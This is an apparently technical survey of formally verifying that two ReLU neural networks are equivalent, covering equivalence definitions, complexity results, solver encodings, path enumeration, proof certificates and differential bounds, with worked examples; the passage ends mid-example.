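# Formal verification that two neural networks are equivalent, and how hard it is to compute

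## What it means to prove that two networks agree

Equivalence verification aims to prove that two trained neural networks give the same answer, or answers close enough for the purpose at hand, on every input in a stated set. If they do not, it aims to find an input on which they differ. The field grew out of formal verification, the older practice of proving that a program does what its author intended. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces that practice to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

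Turing proved that a short routine for factorials matched the mathematical definition of a factorial. A network that recognises cats has no such definition to match, because nobody can write down in mathematics what a picture of a cat is. Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for this reason. Comparing two networks avoids this problem because the old network serves as the specification for the new one. However, a replacement that is equivalent to a faulty network is faulty on the same inputs.

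Most of the demand for equivalence proofs comes from compression. Engineers prune a network (delete neurons or weights), quantize it (store its weights in fewer bits) or distil it (train a small network to imitate a large one). In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) observed that most compression methods come with measurements but no proof. Two networks can have the same measured accuracy and still disagree. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) removed 21% of the weights from a network that reads handwritten digits, then trained it further. Its accuracy on the test images was 96.54% both before and after. Each version gets 3.46% of the images wrong, but not necessarily the same ones. If the errors do not overlap, the two versions disagree on almost 7% of the test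 set.

### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers without loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), the "rectified linear unit", so a layer computes

h = ReLU(W x + b)

and passes h on to the next layer. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Once training ends, the weights and biases no longer change, and the whole network is one fixed function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers.

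Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

This function has a crease along the line x₁ = x₂ and is flat on either side of it. All ReLU networks have this shape, but with more creases. A ReLU neuron has two states. It outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a linear function plus a constant (the literature calls this "linear" for short). The inputs that produce a given pattern of states satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope,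 a region with flat sides. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns and therefore finitely many pieces. The digit network above has 200 hidden neurons, which allows about 10^60 patterns, although many of them may correspond to no input.

Classifiers often end with a softmax function, which uses exponentials to turn the output scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. But softmax preserves the order of the scores, so anyone who only wants to know which label ranks first can ignore it.

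### One test, and all tests at once

Bollig sets a second network beside the maximum network. It has the same layout and less tidy weights:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

It is hard to see from the weights what this network computes. Bollig lists three of its outputs: 3.049 at the input (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Someone who ran only these tests would conclude that it, too, returns the larger of the two numbers, to within a small error.

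Each test settles one input. A proof has to cover a whole set of them, the input region, which is usually a box (a lower and an upper limit for each input) or some other polytope. Take the box in which both inputs run from 0 to 10. Wherever both networks are linear, so is the difference between them, and two lines, x₁ = x₂ and 1.13x₂ = 0.1x₁, cut this box into three triangles on which both networks are linear throughout. A linear function on a triangle takes its largest and its smallest value at the corners. The three triangles have five corners between them, and there the look-alike exceeds the true maximum by these amounts:

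| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Look-alike minus maximum |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.070 |
| (0, 10) | 0.042 |
| (10, 10) | −0.006 |
| (10, 0.885) | 0.011 |
| (10, 0) | 0.853 |

Five evaluations thus prove that the two outputs differ by at most 0.853 at all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. At the two test points inside the box, the difference was at most 0.05, about a seventeenth of the true maximum, because neither point is near the corner (10, 0), where the look-alike outputs 10.853 instead of 10.

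An equivalence verifier is a program that does this job for networks with far too many pieces to list. It takes the two networks, the region, and a definition of agreement with its tolerance. The networks must have the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs, but their inner layouts may differ. The verifier returns either a proof that the networks agree throughout the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region where they violate the definition. In practice, it may also stop without an answer or run out of time, which leaves the question open.

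Counterexamples are easy to trust because anyone can run both networks on the input and compare the outputs. An answer of "equivalent" has no such quick check, so trust in it depends on how the verifier reached it. Teuber and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that counterexamples can also be fed back into training after a failed proof.

### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if it never declares two networks equivalent when they are not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. The two properties are independent. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is perfectly sound and of no use to anyone. The corner method above is both sound and complete, but only because three triangles are few enough to go through one by one. (Albarghouthi uses the same pair of words for a logical formula that encodes a network: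 a sound encoding misses none of the network's behaviour, and a complete one adds none.)

The work a complete method must do depends on how many neurons are unstable. For any neuron, one can compute limits on its input as x ranges over the region. If these limits show that the input is never positive, the neuron outputs 0 throughout, and if they show that it is never negative, the neuron passes its input on unchanged. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. If the input can have either sign, the neuron is unstable and its crease runs through the region. In the look-alike network, on the box from 0 to 10, the input of h₁ runs from 0 to 5.3, so h₁ is stable. The input of h₂ runs from −1 to 11.3 and that of h₃ from −10.3 to 10.3, so both are unstable. Two unstable neurons allow four patterns, and the three that occur in the box are the three triangles. Each further unstable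 neuron can double the number of cases.

To avoid the doubling, many verifiers use an over-approximation, which is a simple set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly some it cannot. The crudest kind is an interval for each neuron. In the maximum network on the same box, x₁ − x₂ lies between −10 and 10, so h₁ lies between 0 and 10; h₂ also lies between 0 and 10, and h₃ is 0. Adding the intervals gives an output between 0 and 20, but the true range is 0 to 10. An output of 20 would need x₂ = 10 and x₁ − x₂ = 10, hence x₁ = 20, which is outside the box. The interval calculation includes it because it bounds h₁ and h₂ independently.

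The bound of 20 is still true, so a verifier that relies on it remains sound, but it can prove less. For example, it cannot prove that the output stays below 15, even though this is correct, because the bound allows values between 15 and 20. Apparent counterexamples in that range are called spurious. A verifier can detect them by running the network on the candidate input. It can then split the region into smaller parts, where the intervals are tighter, and try again on each.

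The loss is more serious for pairs of networks. If we bound the maximum network and an exact copy of it separately, then subtract one interval from the other, we can conclude only that the difference lies between −20 and 20, even though it is 0 everywhere. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar example with two copies of a small network on a square of inputs. In that example, tracking the difference itself from layer to layer gives a bound of exactly [0, 0].

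Completeness guarantees an answer only given unlimited time, so it indicates little about what a verifier can achieve in two minutes. The tool that Teuber and colleagues built for their 2024 paper cuts the region only along the input axes, so they cannot guarantee that it is complete. In their evaluation, it still proved more pairs equivalent within the time limit than the complete solvers they compared it with. Soundness, in this literature, usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds at each step, and Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the available equivalence tools lack a principled argument that their verdicts still hold under rounding.

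### Exact, epsilon- and top-1 equivalence

Let f be the reference network, g its replacement and X the input region. The strictest definition is exact equivalence:

f(x) = g(x) for every x in X

Exact equivalence is a suitable requirement when someone rewrites a network without intending to change the function it computes, for instance to run it on different hardware. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) studies this case and calls it implementation equivalence. For a pruned or retrained network, exact equivalence is nearly always too strict, since even a tiny change to one output on one input violates it.

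Epsilon-equivalence allows a fixed tolerance ε:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the difference vector. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, consider three norms: the sum of the gaps in the individual outputs (L1), their Euclidean length (L2), and the largest single gap (L∞). The examples here use L∞ unless stated otherwise. On the box from 0 to 10, the maximum network and its look-alike are epsilon-equivalent for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.5. Epsilon-equivalence suits regression, where the output is a quantity such as a price or a temperature and a small error does little harm.

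Approximate equivalence is not an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense because, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out, it need not be transitive. If g stays within ε of f, and a third network h stays within ε of g, then h is only guaranteed to stay within 2ε of f. A team that compresses a network in five steps and proves each step to within 0.01 therefore has a guarantee of 0.05 at the end. Exact equivalence is transitive, so it carries over any number of steps.

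Top-1 equivalence is meant for classifiers, and it disregards the size of the scores:

argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in X

Here argmax is the position of the highest score, which is the label the network assigns. Scores of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) both give label 2, so this definition treats them as equivalent. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the k highest-scoring labels must come in the same order.

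Neither of these two relaxed definitions implies the other. If one network outputs scores of (0.51, 0.49) and the other outputs (0.49, 0.51), the scores differ by only 0.02 in each place, but the labels are different. Scores of (10, 0) and (1, 0) give the same label even though the first score differs by 9. Teuber and colleagues report trained classifiers that are epsilon-equivalent on a region but not top-1 equivalent there. However, if every score changes by less than ε, the gap between any two scores changes by less than 2ε, so both networks give the same label wherever f scores its top label at least 2ε above the rest.

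A network from Eleftheriadis and colleagues shows the opposite case, same labels and distant scores, over a whole region. Its two inputs each run from 0 to 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2, y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2

Suppose an engineer prunes the network by deleting h₁. The scores for labels 1 and 2 then shift by 2h₁ and h₁. At the input (0, 1), where h₁ reaches its maximum of 2, the scores go from (3, −6) to (−1, −4), so the pruned network is not epsilon-equivalent to the original for any ε up to 4. But label 1 leads label 2 by 3h₁ + h₂ in the original and by h₂ in the pruned version, and h₂ is at least 1 everywhere on this square. Both networks therefore give label 1 everywhere on the square, so they are top-1 equivalent. They are exactly equivalent in one corner of the square, a quarter of its area, where h₁ is 0.

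Which definition to prove therefore depends on how the output is used. If a controller uses the scores in a further calculation, matching labels are not enough. If only the label leaves the system, a bound on the difference in scores may be stricter than necessary and still not guarantee that the labels match. The choice does not depend on the compression method, since pruned, quantized and distilled networks have all been studied under both definitions.

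Comparing top labels requires a rule for ties, and authors choose different ones. Albarghouthi assumes that there are no ties. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give a tie to the label with the lower number. Bollig assigns labels the same way but defines equivalence by comparing the full sets of top-scoring labels. In the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues, every label that comes top in f, ties included, must also come top in g. Suppose f gives (1, 1) and g gives (1, 0). Under the lower-number rule, the networks agree because both choose label 1. Under Bollig's definition, they disagree because the sets are {1, 2} and {1}. They also disagree under the 2024 wording, because label 2 ties for the top in f but not in g. If the two networks are swapped, the 2024 wording, read literally, counts them as equivalent, since label 1 is still among the top labels of g. In a ReLU network, exact ties can fill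 an entire piece of the input space. Where all neurons of the last hidden layer output 0, the scores are the final biases, and two of those may be equal.

### Which inputs the proof should cover

All three definitions contain the words "for every x in X", so calling two networks equivalent is meaningful only for a stated X, and the choice of X can matter more than the choice of definition. For example, the outputs of the maximum network and the look-alike differ by at most about 0.062 when both inputs run from 1 to 10, but by as much as 0.853 when they run from 0 to 10. If negative inputs are allowed, the difference can be much larger. At (−10, −10), the maximum is −10, but the look-alike outputs 0.07, which is the lowest value it can produce because its output weights and final constant are all positive.

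Albarghouthi calls it "highly unlikely in practice" that two image classifiers will agree on every possible image, and he adds that most combinations of pixels are noise whose label doesn't matter to anyone. He therefore proposes taking a finite set of real images and requiring the same label on every slightly brighter or darker variant of each one, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. His condition allows f and g to receive different variants of the same image, so they must be robust to small changes as well as agree.

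Much of the experimental work uses local regions of this kind. For their digit networks, Teuber and colleagues reused 100 reference images from earlier research. Around each image, they either let all 784 pixels vary by a few units (a "ball" in the L∞ norm, with a radius between 3 and 6) or let 15 to 24 chosen pixels take any value and kept the rest fixed. Equivalence on such regions can often be proved, but the value of these proofs is less clear. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a ball of radius 5 fills at most about one part in 10^1103 of the space of all such images. Volume is a crude measure because nearly all of that space is noise, but the next digit somebody writes by hand will almost certainly lie outside all hundred balls too, so the proofs don't cover it. Teuber and colleagues repeat the same criticism from earlier work, that closeness in pixel values need not correspond to anything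 meaningful about the picture.

On larger regions, the claim of equivalence tends to be false. Pruning changes what a network does, and on a large region the change will usually flip a label somewhere, so top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove there, according to the 2024 paper. In their 2021 paper, Teuber and colleagues tested nine pairs of networks that were equivalent on certain parts of the input space, as they had been trained to be. When they sampled random inputs elsewhere, they collected 100 points of disagreement for each pair. Their method also slows down as the region grows, because more neurons become unstable, and as ε shrinks.

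A proof of equivalence can cover a region larger than a tiny ball but smaller than the whole input space. For classifiers of particle collisions, where the hardware must decide under strict time limits and small networks are valuable, the 2024 paper uses boxes that reach from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations on normalised inputs. It requires the two networks to give the same label only where the reference network is sufficiently confident (delta-top-1 equivalence). This guarantee excludes inputs on which the reference network is less confident, but nobody has to pick the inputs it covers in advance.

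### Finding a disagreement and ruling one out

Complexity theory has a counterpart to the difference between a counterexample, which anyone can check, and a proof, which has to account for every piece. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Do f and g disagree anywhere in X?" is in NP, because a single input on which they disagree is such evidence. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. "Do f and g agree everywhere in X?" is in coNP, because the same input shows that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of evidence for a "yes" to this second question that is always short. The "complete" problems in each class are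 the hardest, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different and that no such algorithm exists. Teuber and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for ReLU networks, finding a violation of epsilon-equivalence is NP-complete and proving that there is none is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues extends the result to top-1 equivalence. Unless P equals NP, every verifier that is both sound and complete must therefore take more than polynomial time on some pairs of networks.

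## Giving both networks to an exact solver

Worst-case hardness does not determine how long a particular pair of networks will take to check. Exact methods write both networks, the input region and the violation of equivalence as one list of constraints, then search for values that satisfy all of them. If a solver finds such values, they contain a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the networks are equivalent on the region.

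### The product network

The list begins with a single set of input variables, which both networks share, and the inequalities that define the region. Each network then contributes variables for its own neurons. The two halves meet again only in the last constraint, which states the violation. The result is the product network, one larger network that runs both on the same input. For the maximum network and its look-alike, on the box from 0 to 10 and with a tolerance of 0.5, the list is as follows (the look-alike's neurons are now k₁ to k₃):

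0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

k₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), k₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), k₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), y′ = 0.24k₁ + 0.84k₂ + 0.97k₃ + 0.07

y′ − y ≥ 0.5 or y − y′ ≥ 0.5

The counterexample (10, 0) satisfies every line. If 1 replaces 0.5 in the last line, no input does.

The last line is the negation of epsilon-equivalence. Equivalence is a claim about every input, and a solver checks it by searching for an input that violates it. The claim holds exactly when no such input exists. Only this line changes between definitions of equivalence, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues write it out for each. Exact equivalence fails if at least one output differs. Top-1 equivalence fails if, for some pair of different labels i and j, one network ranks i first and the other ranks j first. Ten labels give 90 such pairs. The implementation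 by Eleftheriadis and colleagues does not support the Euclidean norm, which needs squares.

A verifier built for single networks can take the product network as its input. Teuber and colleagues (2021) object that the combined weight matrices are considerably larger and that networks of different depths need padding before they can be combined.

### A single ReLU, in logic and in integers

Apart from the ReLUs and the "or" in the last line, the whole list is linear. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be true, so it can take each ReLU as an either-or statement. With z for the neuron's input and h for its output, Eleftheriadis and colleagues write

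(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

Most SMT solvers cannot handle exponentials, which rules out softmax, sigmoid and tanh. One set of networks therefore used "hard tanh", which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged, raises lower values to −1 and reduces higher values to 1.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) has no "or". It maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. To express a ReLU, one adds a binary variable r, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and a lower limit L and an upper limit U on z over the region:

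h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·r, h ≤ z − L·(1 − r)

If r = 0, the third constraint forces h to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If r = 1, the fourth gives h ≤ z, so h = z. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) applies an encoding of this kind to networks for power systems. It is usually called "big-M", after the large constant M that often replaces −L and U.

Large constants are a poor choice, though. A MILP solver usually starts by letting r take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that it can solve fast. For the look-alike's neuron k₂, the limits on the box are L = −1 and U = 11.3. When the neuron's input is 0, its true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any output up to 0.92. With L = −1000 and U = 1000, they allow up to 500, so the relaxed problem proves almost nothing.

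However, MILP can also maximise the difference between the outputs, so the user does not need to test one tolerance after another. The maximum is the smallest bound that holds, which is 0.853 for the pair above.

### Branching on unstable neurons

One linear equation describes a stable neuron throughout the region, so the neuron needs neither the "or" nor the binary variable. Each unstable neuron leaves a choice for the solver to make. Albarghouthi mentions that training can be biased towards networks in which most ReLUs are stable.

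*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how solvers based on linear programming work. The solver first drops the ReLU conditions and solves the linear part that remains. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the whole problem. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU conditions, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one adding z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other adding z ≤ 0 and h = 0. It repeats the process on each subproblem, producing a search tree.

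With n unstable neurons, the tree can have 2^n leaves. Comparing two networks can require a much larger tree than verifying one because the unstable neurons of both count. If each network has 20, the tree can have about a trillion leaves, compared with about a million for either network alone.

Most of these patterns may be impossible. The example pair has three unstable neurons on the box, h₁, k₂ and k₃, which allow eight patterns. But h₁ and k₃ both switch at the line x₁ = x₂, so only three patterns cover any area, and the other five are confined to that line or the corner (0, 0). A good solver doesn't visit all eight. Once it has made h₁ active, x₁ is at least x₂, and a simple bound calculation shows that k₃ passes its input on unchanged. Solvers also close a branch as soon as its linear constraints have no solution. If two choices are enough to cause a contradiction, some solvers record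 that pair and avoid it in the rest of the tree.

### What general solvers have managed

Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz published a mixed-integer encoding for pairs of networks in 2020, in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*. Later papers call it MILPEquiv. It accepts networks with different layouts and can compute the largest radius around a data point within which equivalence holds. According to the 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues, it worked well on several small instances, such as two classifiers for 8 × 8 pixel digits with a combined 84 ReLU neurons.

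Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave their formulas to Z3, a widely used SMT solver, on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per question. Their smallest task has ten binary inputs, and the correct label is "true" if three or more consecutive inputs are 1. They compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two:

| Hidden neurons | Exact | L1, ε = 5 | L∞, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
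| 10 and 5 + 5 | differ, 0.04 s | equivalent, 35 s | equivalent, 48 s | differ, 0.2 s |
| 20 and 10 + 10 | differ, 0.08 s | differ, 0.2 s | equivalent, 157 s | differ, 0.4 s |
| 35 and 15 + 15 | differ, 0.1 s | equivalent, 385 s | equivalent, 531 s | equivalent, 182 s |
| 50 and 20 + 20 | differ, 0.2 s | differ, 245 s | time-out | differ, 86 s |
| 100 and 30 + 30 | differ, 0.4 s | time-out | out of memory | differ, 240 s |

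On three larger pairs, Z3 found further counterexamples but did not prove any of them equivalent. The largest pair it proved equivalent has 65 hidden neurons in total. A ten-bit vector has only 1,024 possible values, so if only bit vectors count as inputs, running both networks on all of them would quickly settle all of these questions.

A weaker claim can take longer to prove. If the gaps between the outputs add up to less than 5, no single gap can reach 10, so the second claim is weaker than the first. Z3 proved both claims in two cases, and each time it took longer to prove the weaker one.

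On full-size digit images, with 784 inputs and up to 600 hidden neurons per pair, Z3 found a counterexample to equivalence in 19 of 20 runs, each within two minutes, and ran out of memory in the other. Eleftheriadis and colleagues also compared versions of a lane-keeping car controller from different stages of the same training run. Z3 showed in two seconds that the versions are not exactly equal, but could not determine within ten minutes whether their outputs stay within 0.5 of each other.

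Z3's limits show most clearly on networks that are almost the same. It proved a digit network with 5.6 million parameters equivalent to an exact copy of itself in about 25 minutes, presumably because the two halves of the formula match term by term. Eleftheriadis and colleagues then altered one parameter in a copy of a network with only ten hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters. Z3 still proved both epsilon-equivalence claims in 30 seconds but timed out on top-1 equivalence. With two altered parameters, it timed out on all three. At least eight of the ten hidden neurons are identical in both versions, so at most 4,096 activation patterns can occur. Doubling the number of neurons therefore doesn't explain the failure on its own. More likely, Z3 does not use the similarity between the networks once the formulas no longer match.

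### Geometric path enumeration, step by step

NNEquiv, a tool Teuber and colleagues built in 2021, pushes entire sets of inputs through the networks and calls a linear-programming solver for the subproblems, instead of giving the whole search to a general solver. This technique, geometric path enumeration, already existed for single networks, and they extended it to pairs.

The sets are star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and it contains every point

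x = c + Gα with α in P

A zonotope is the special case in which each entry of α merely has its own interval. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Describe the input region as a star set.
2. At each linear layer, replace c by Wc + b and G by WG. This step is exact and leaves P alone.
3. At each ReLU neuron, find out whether its input can take both signs on P. If so, cut P in two along the hyperplane where the input is 0. In the inactive part, set the neuron's entry of c and its row of G to 0.
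4. When a piece reaches the output of the first network, store its c and G. Return to the original c and G and feed them into the second network, but keep P as the first network has cut it.
5. When the piece, perhaps after further cuts, reaches the output of the second network, compare the two outputs on the final P.

Because α keeps its meaning throughout, each value of α refers to the same input in both networks. The difference between the outputs is therefore the linear function (c_f − c_g) + (G_f − G_g)α, and the tool only has to check whether its size can reach ε on P. A zonotope bound, which needs no solver, is often enough to decide this. Otherwise, the tool decides it by solving a linear program.

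For top-1 equivalence, the tool splits the final P again, into one part for each label that f can rank first. It then checks that, on each part, g scores no other label higher than that one. The number of linear programs needed grows with the square of the number of labels.

For the example pair, α can be the input itself, so P starts as the box. In the maximum network, only h₁ causes a cut, along x₁ = x₂. The half with x₁ ≥ x₂ then enters the look-alike, where k₂ cuts it again. The half with x₁ ≤ x₂ passes through whole, since k₂ is active and k₃ inactive everywhere on it. Three pieces remain, and on them y′ − y is:

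- 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07, where x₁ ≥ x₂ and k₂ is inactive
- −0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07, where x₁ ≥ x₂ and k₂ is active
- −0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ + 0.07, where x₁ ≤ x₂

These are the three triangles of the corner method, so the largest difference is again 0.853, at (10, 0).

### Run times and numerical trouble

Teuber and colleagues tested NNEquiv on nine pairs. Four pairs come from ACAS Xu, a family of networks for airborne collision avoidance with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. They compared two of these networks with retrained copies and with smaller networks that had learned to imitate them. The other five pairs classify digits of 8 × 8 pixels. For each pair they chose a region that was hard for the plain algorithm, then measured how much various shortcuts help:

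| Variant of NNEquiv | Total time for nine pairs |
|---|---|
| Cut at every unstable neuron | 54,390 s |
| Over-approximate first, cut only if the proof fails | 2,489 s |
| As above, with smaller linear programs | 1,631 s |
| Start each branch with as many cuts as any earlier branch needed | 19,191 s |
| Start each branch with one cut fewer than the previous branch needed | 1,553 s |
| Hypothetical version that knows the right number in advance | 635 s |

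The largest gain comes from over-approximation. The tool encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram instead of cutting, which adds one variable to the zonotope. If the resulting set is too large to prove equivalence, the tool goes back and makes a real cut. But the error from the enclosures accumulates from layer to layer, so some stable neurons look unstable. Cutting at these neurons wastes time, and the tool cannot easily distinguish them from the unstable ones. Only the first candidate on a path is certain to be unstable.

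Postponing cuts can also be slower, because the tool must then attempt a proof at every inner node of the tree as well as at the leaves. The last two practical variants estimate how many cuts a branch will need. A bad estimate made the tool about twelve times slower than the third variant, and a good one reduced the running time by 5%. The hypothetical version shows that better estimates could speed up the tool by at most another factor of about 2.4.

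Comparing two similar networks also causes numerical problems. In the example pair, both networks have a crease on the same line. If the look-alike's k₃ were ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.02x₂), its crease would tilt slightly, leaving a sliver less than 0.1 wide between the two lines. Truncating a network's weights produces many such slivers, and linear-programming solvers handle tiny regions badly. Teuber and colleagues saw one solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before, and sometimes report that the problem was infeasible. When "infeasible" is wrong, the verifier discards a piece that may contain a counterexample. NNEquiv therefore discards a branch only after a solver that uses exact fractions has confirmed at least once that it is empty.

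Whether NNEquiv or MILPEquiv was faster depended on the number of inputs. With ε = 0.05, NNEquiv proved the four ACAS Xu pairs equivalent in 85 to 327 seconds. MILPEquiv reached the three-hour limit on three of them and took 320 seconds on the fourth, where NNEquiv took 109. On the digit pairs, which have 64 inputs instead of five, MILPEquiv was faster in four cases out of five, and in one of them it took 3.9 seconds while NNEquiv took 94.5. Teuber and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their linear-programming solver, which was about ten times slower on the digit problems.

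With two minutes per attempt, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of 900 regions, while MILPEquiv found one in only 305 of them. Skipping the calculation of tight ReLU limits raised MILPEquiv's count only to 315. Teuber and colleagues suspect that MILPEquiv loses time looking for a first assignment of the binary variables that satisfies all constraints, whereas NNEquiv fixes the neurons' states as it goes. The test measures speed more than usefulness, because each region was a ball around a point where random sampling had already found a disagreement.

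Exact methods are therefore a sensible choice when the networks have different layouts, such as a large network and a small one trained to imitate it, or when they have few inputs and the tolerance is tight. They are also worth running when the user expects a counterexample, because finding one tends to be much faster than proving equivalence. When only the precision of the weights has changed, Teuber and colleagues themselves recommend methods that bound the difference between the networks directly. Published proofs of equivalence between different networks cover networks of up to a few hundred neurons, and only on restricted input regions. For larger networks, the limit is the number of pieces, the size of the linear programs or the memory.

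### Certificates for "no counterexample exists"

A solver's answer of "equivalent" could be wrong because of a bug in its thousands of lines of code or, in most tools, because of rounding errors. Solvers can remove much of this risk by producing a certificate that a small separate program can check.

For linear constraints, a certificate is a list of multipliers. Take the first of the three pieces above, with ε = 1. A violation there would need

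0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 ≥ 1

The certificate consists of two multipliers, 0.0783 for the constraint x₁ ≤ 10 and 0.9511 for x₂ ≥ 0. Multiplying and adding gives 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ ≤ 0.783, so the left side is at most 0.853 and cannot reach 1. Checking this takes one sum, however long the solver searched for the multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

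For a network with ReLUs, the certificate is a tree. In 2022 Isac and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou, a verifier for single networks that branches as described above. Each inner node of the proof tree records a split on one neuron, and each leaf holds the multipliers for a contradiction. The tree can also contain lemmas, such as "this ReLU's output is at most 5, so its input is at most 5", each with its own justification. The checker doesn't need to search. It confirms that the constraints at the root match the original question, that every split covers both states of a neuron, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every leaf yields a contradiction.

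Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 safety questions about ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "no violation exists" for 113 of them. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected 77 leaves. The rejected leaves came from 16 questions, with a large share from one question. The SMT solver cvc5 then solved each rejected leaf in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's result. Recording the proofs lengthened the run time by 5.7% on average. However, Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording, and the certificate does not cover that step.

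Proof size is the greater obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues counted an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per proof on the ACAS Xu questions that all their variants could solve. Many of these lists justify lemmas that no later step uses. Tracing each contradiction back to the lemmas it needs, and deleting the rest during the run, reduced the average to about 59,000. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 9, while solving time rose from 266 seconds to 300. Without deletion, 57 of the 180 runs exhausted 16 GB of memory; none did with it, although 29 reached the five-hour limit. The largest networks in this evaluation had 1,750 ReLU neurons, and the questions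 about them concerned small changes to single images.

The checker can contain errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker whose use of Farkas' lemma is backed by a proof in the theorem prover Imandra. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write in *PICID* that this checker lacks basic optimisations and works only for small networks. Their tool, PICID, combines Marabou with a modern logic solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. The independent checker has not been formally proved correct, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave one wrong answer in the evaluation, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

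All of these evaluations concern properties of single networks. The same tools could certify equivalence if run on the product network, but the proof tree would then have to split on the unstable neurons of both networks.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) extended Z3 so that each answer of "no solution" comes with a certificate, including Farkas multipliers for the linear steps. His checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 formulas in his test set, which came from the verification of ordinary programs. He also found cases in which Z3 wrongly reports that a formula has no solution. In an equivalence check, such an error would make two different networks appear equivalent. The proofs by Eleftheriadis and colleagues (2022) rely on Z3's answer alone.

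## Bounding the difference layer by layer

A pruned network usually shares most of its weights with the original. Differential verification relies on this similarity, while a solver that searches the product network makes little use of it. The method pairs each neuron of one network with the neuron in the same position in the other, bounds how far their values can differ, and carries these bounds from layer to layer up to the outputs. If the final bounds stay within ε, the networks are epsilon-equivalent on the region.

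### Why separate bounds fail

Take two small networks with a single input x, which runs from −1 to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x), g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) + ReLU(−x)

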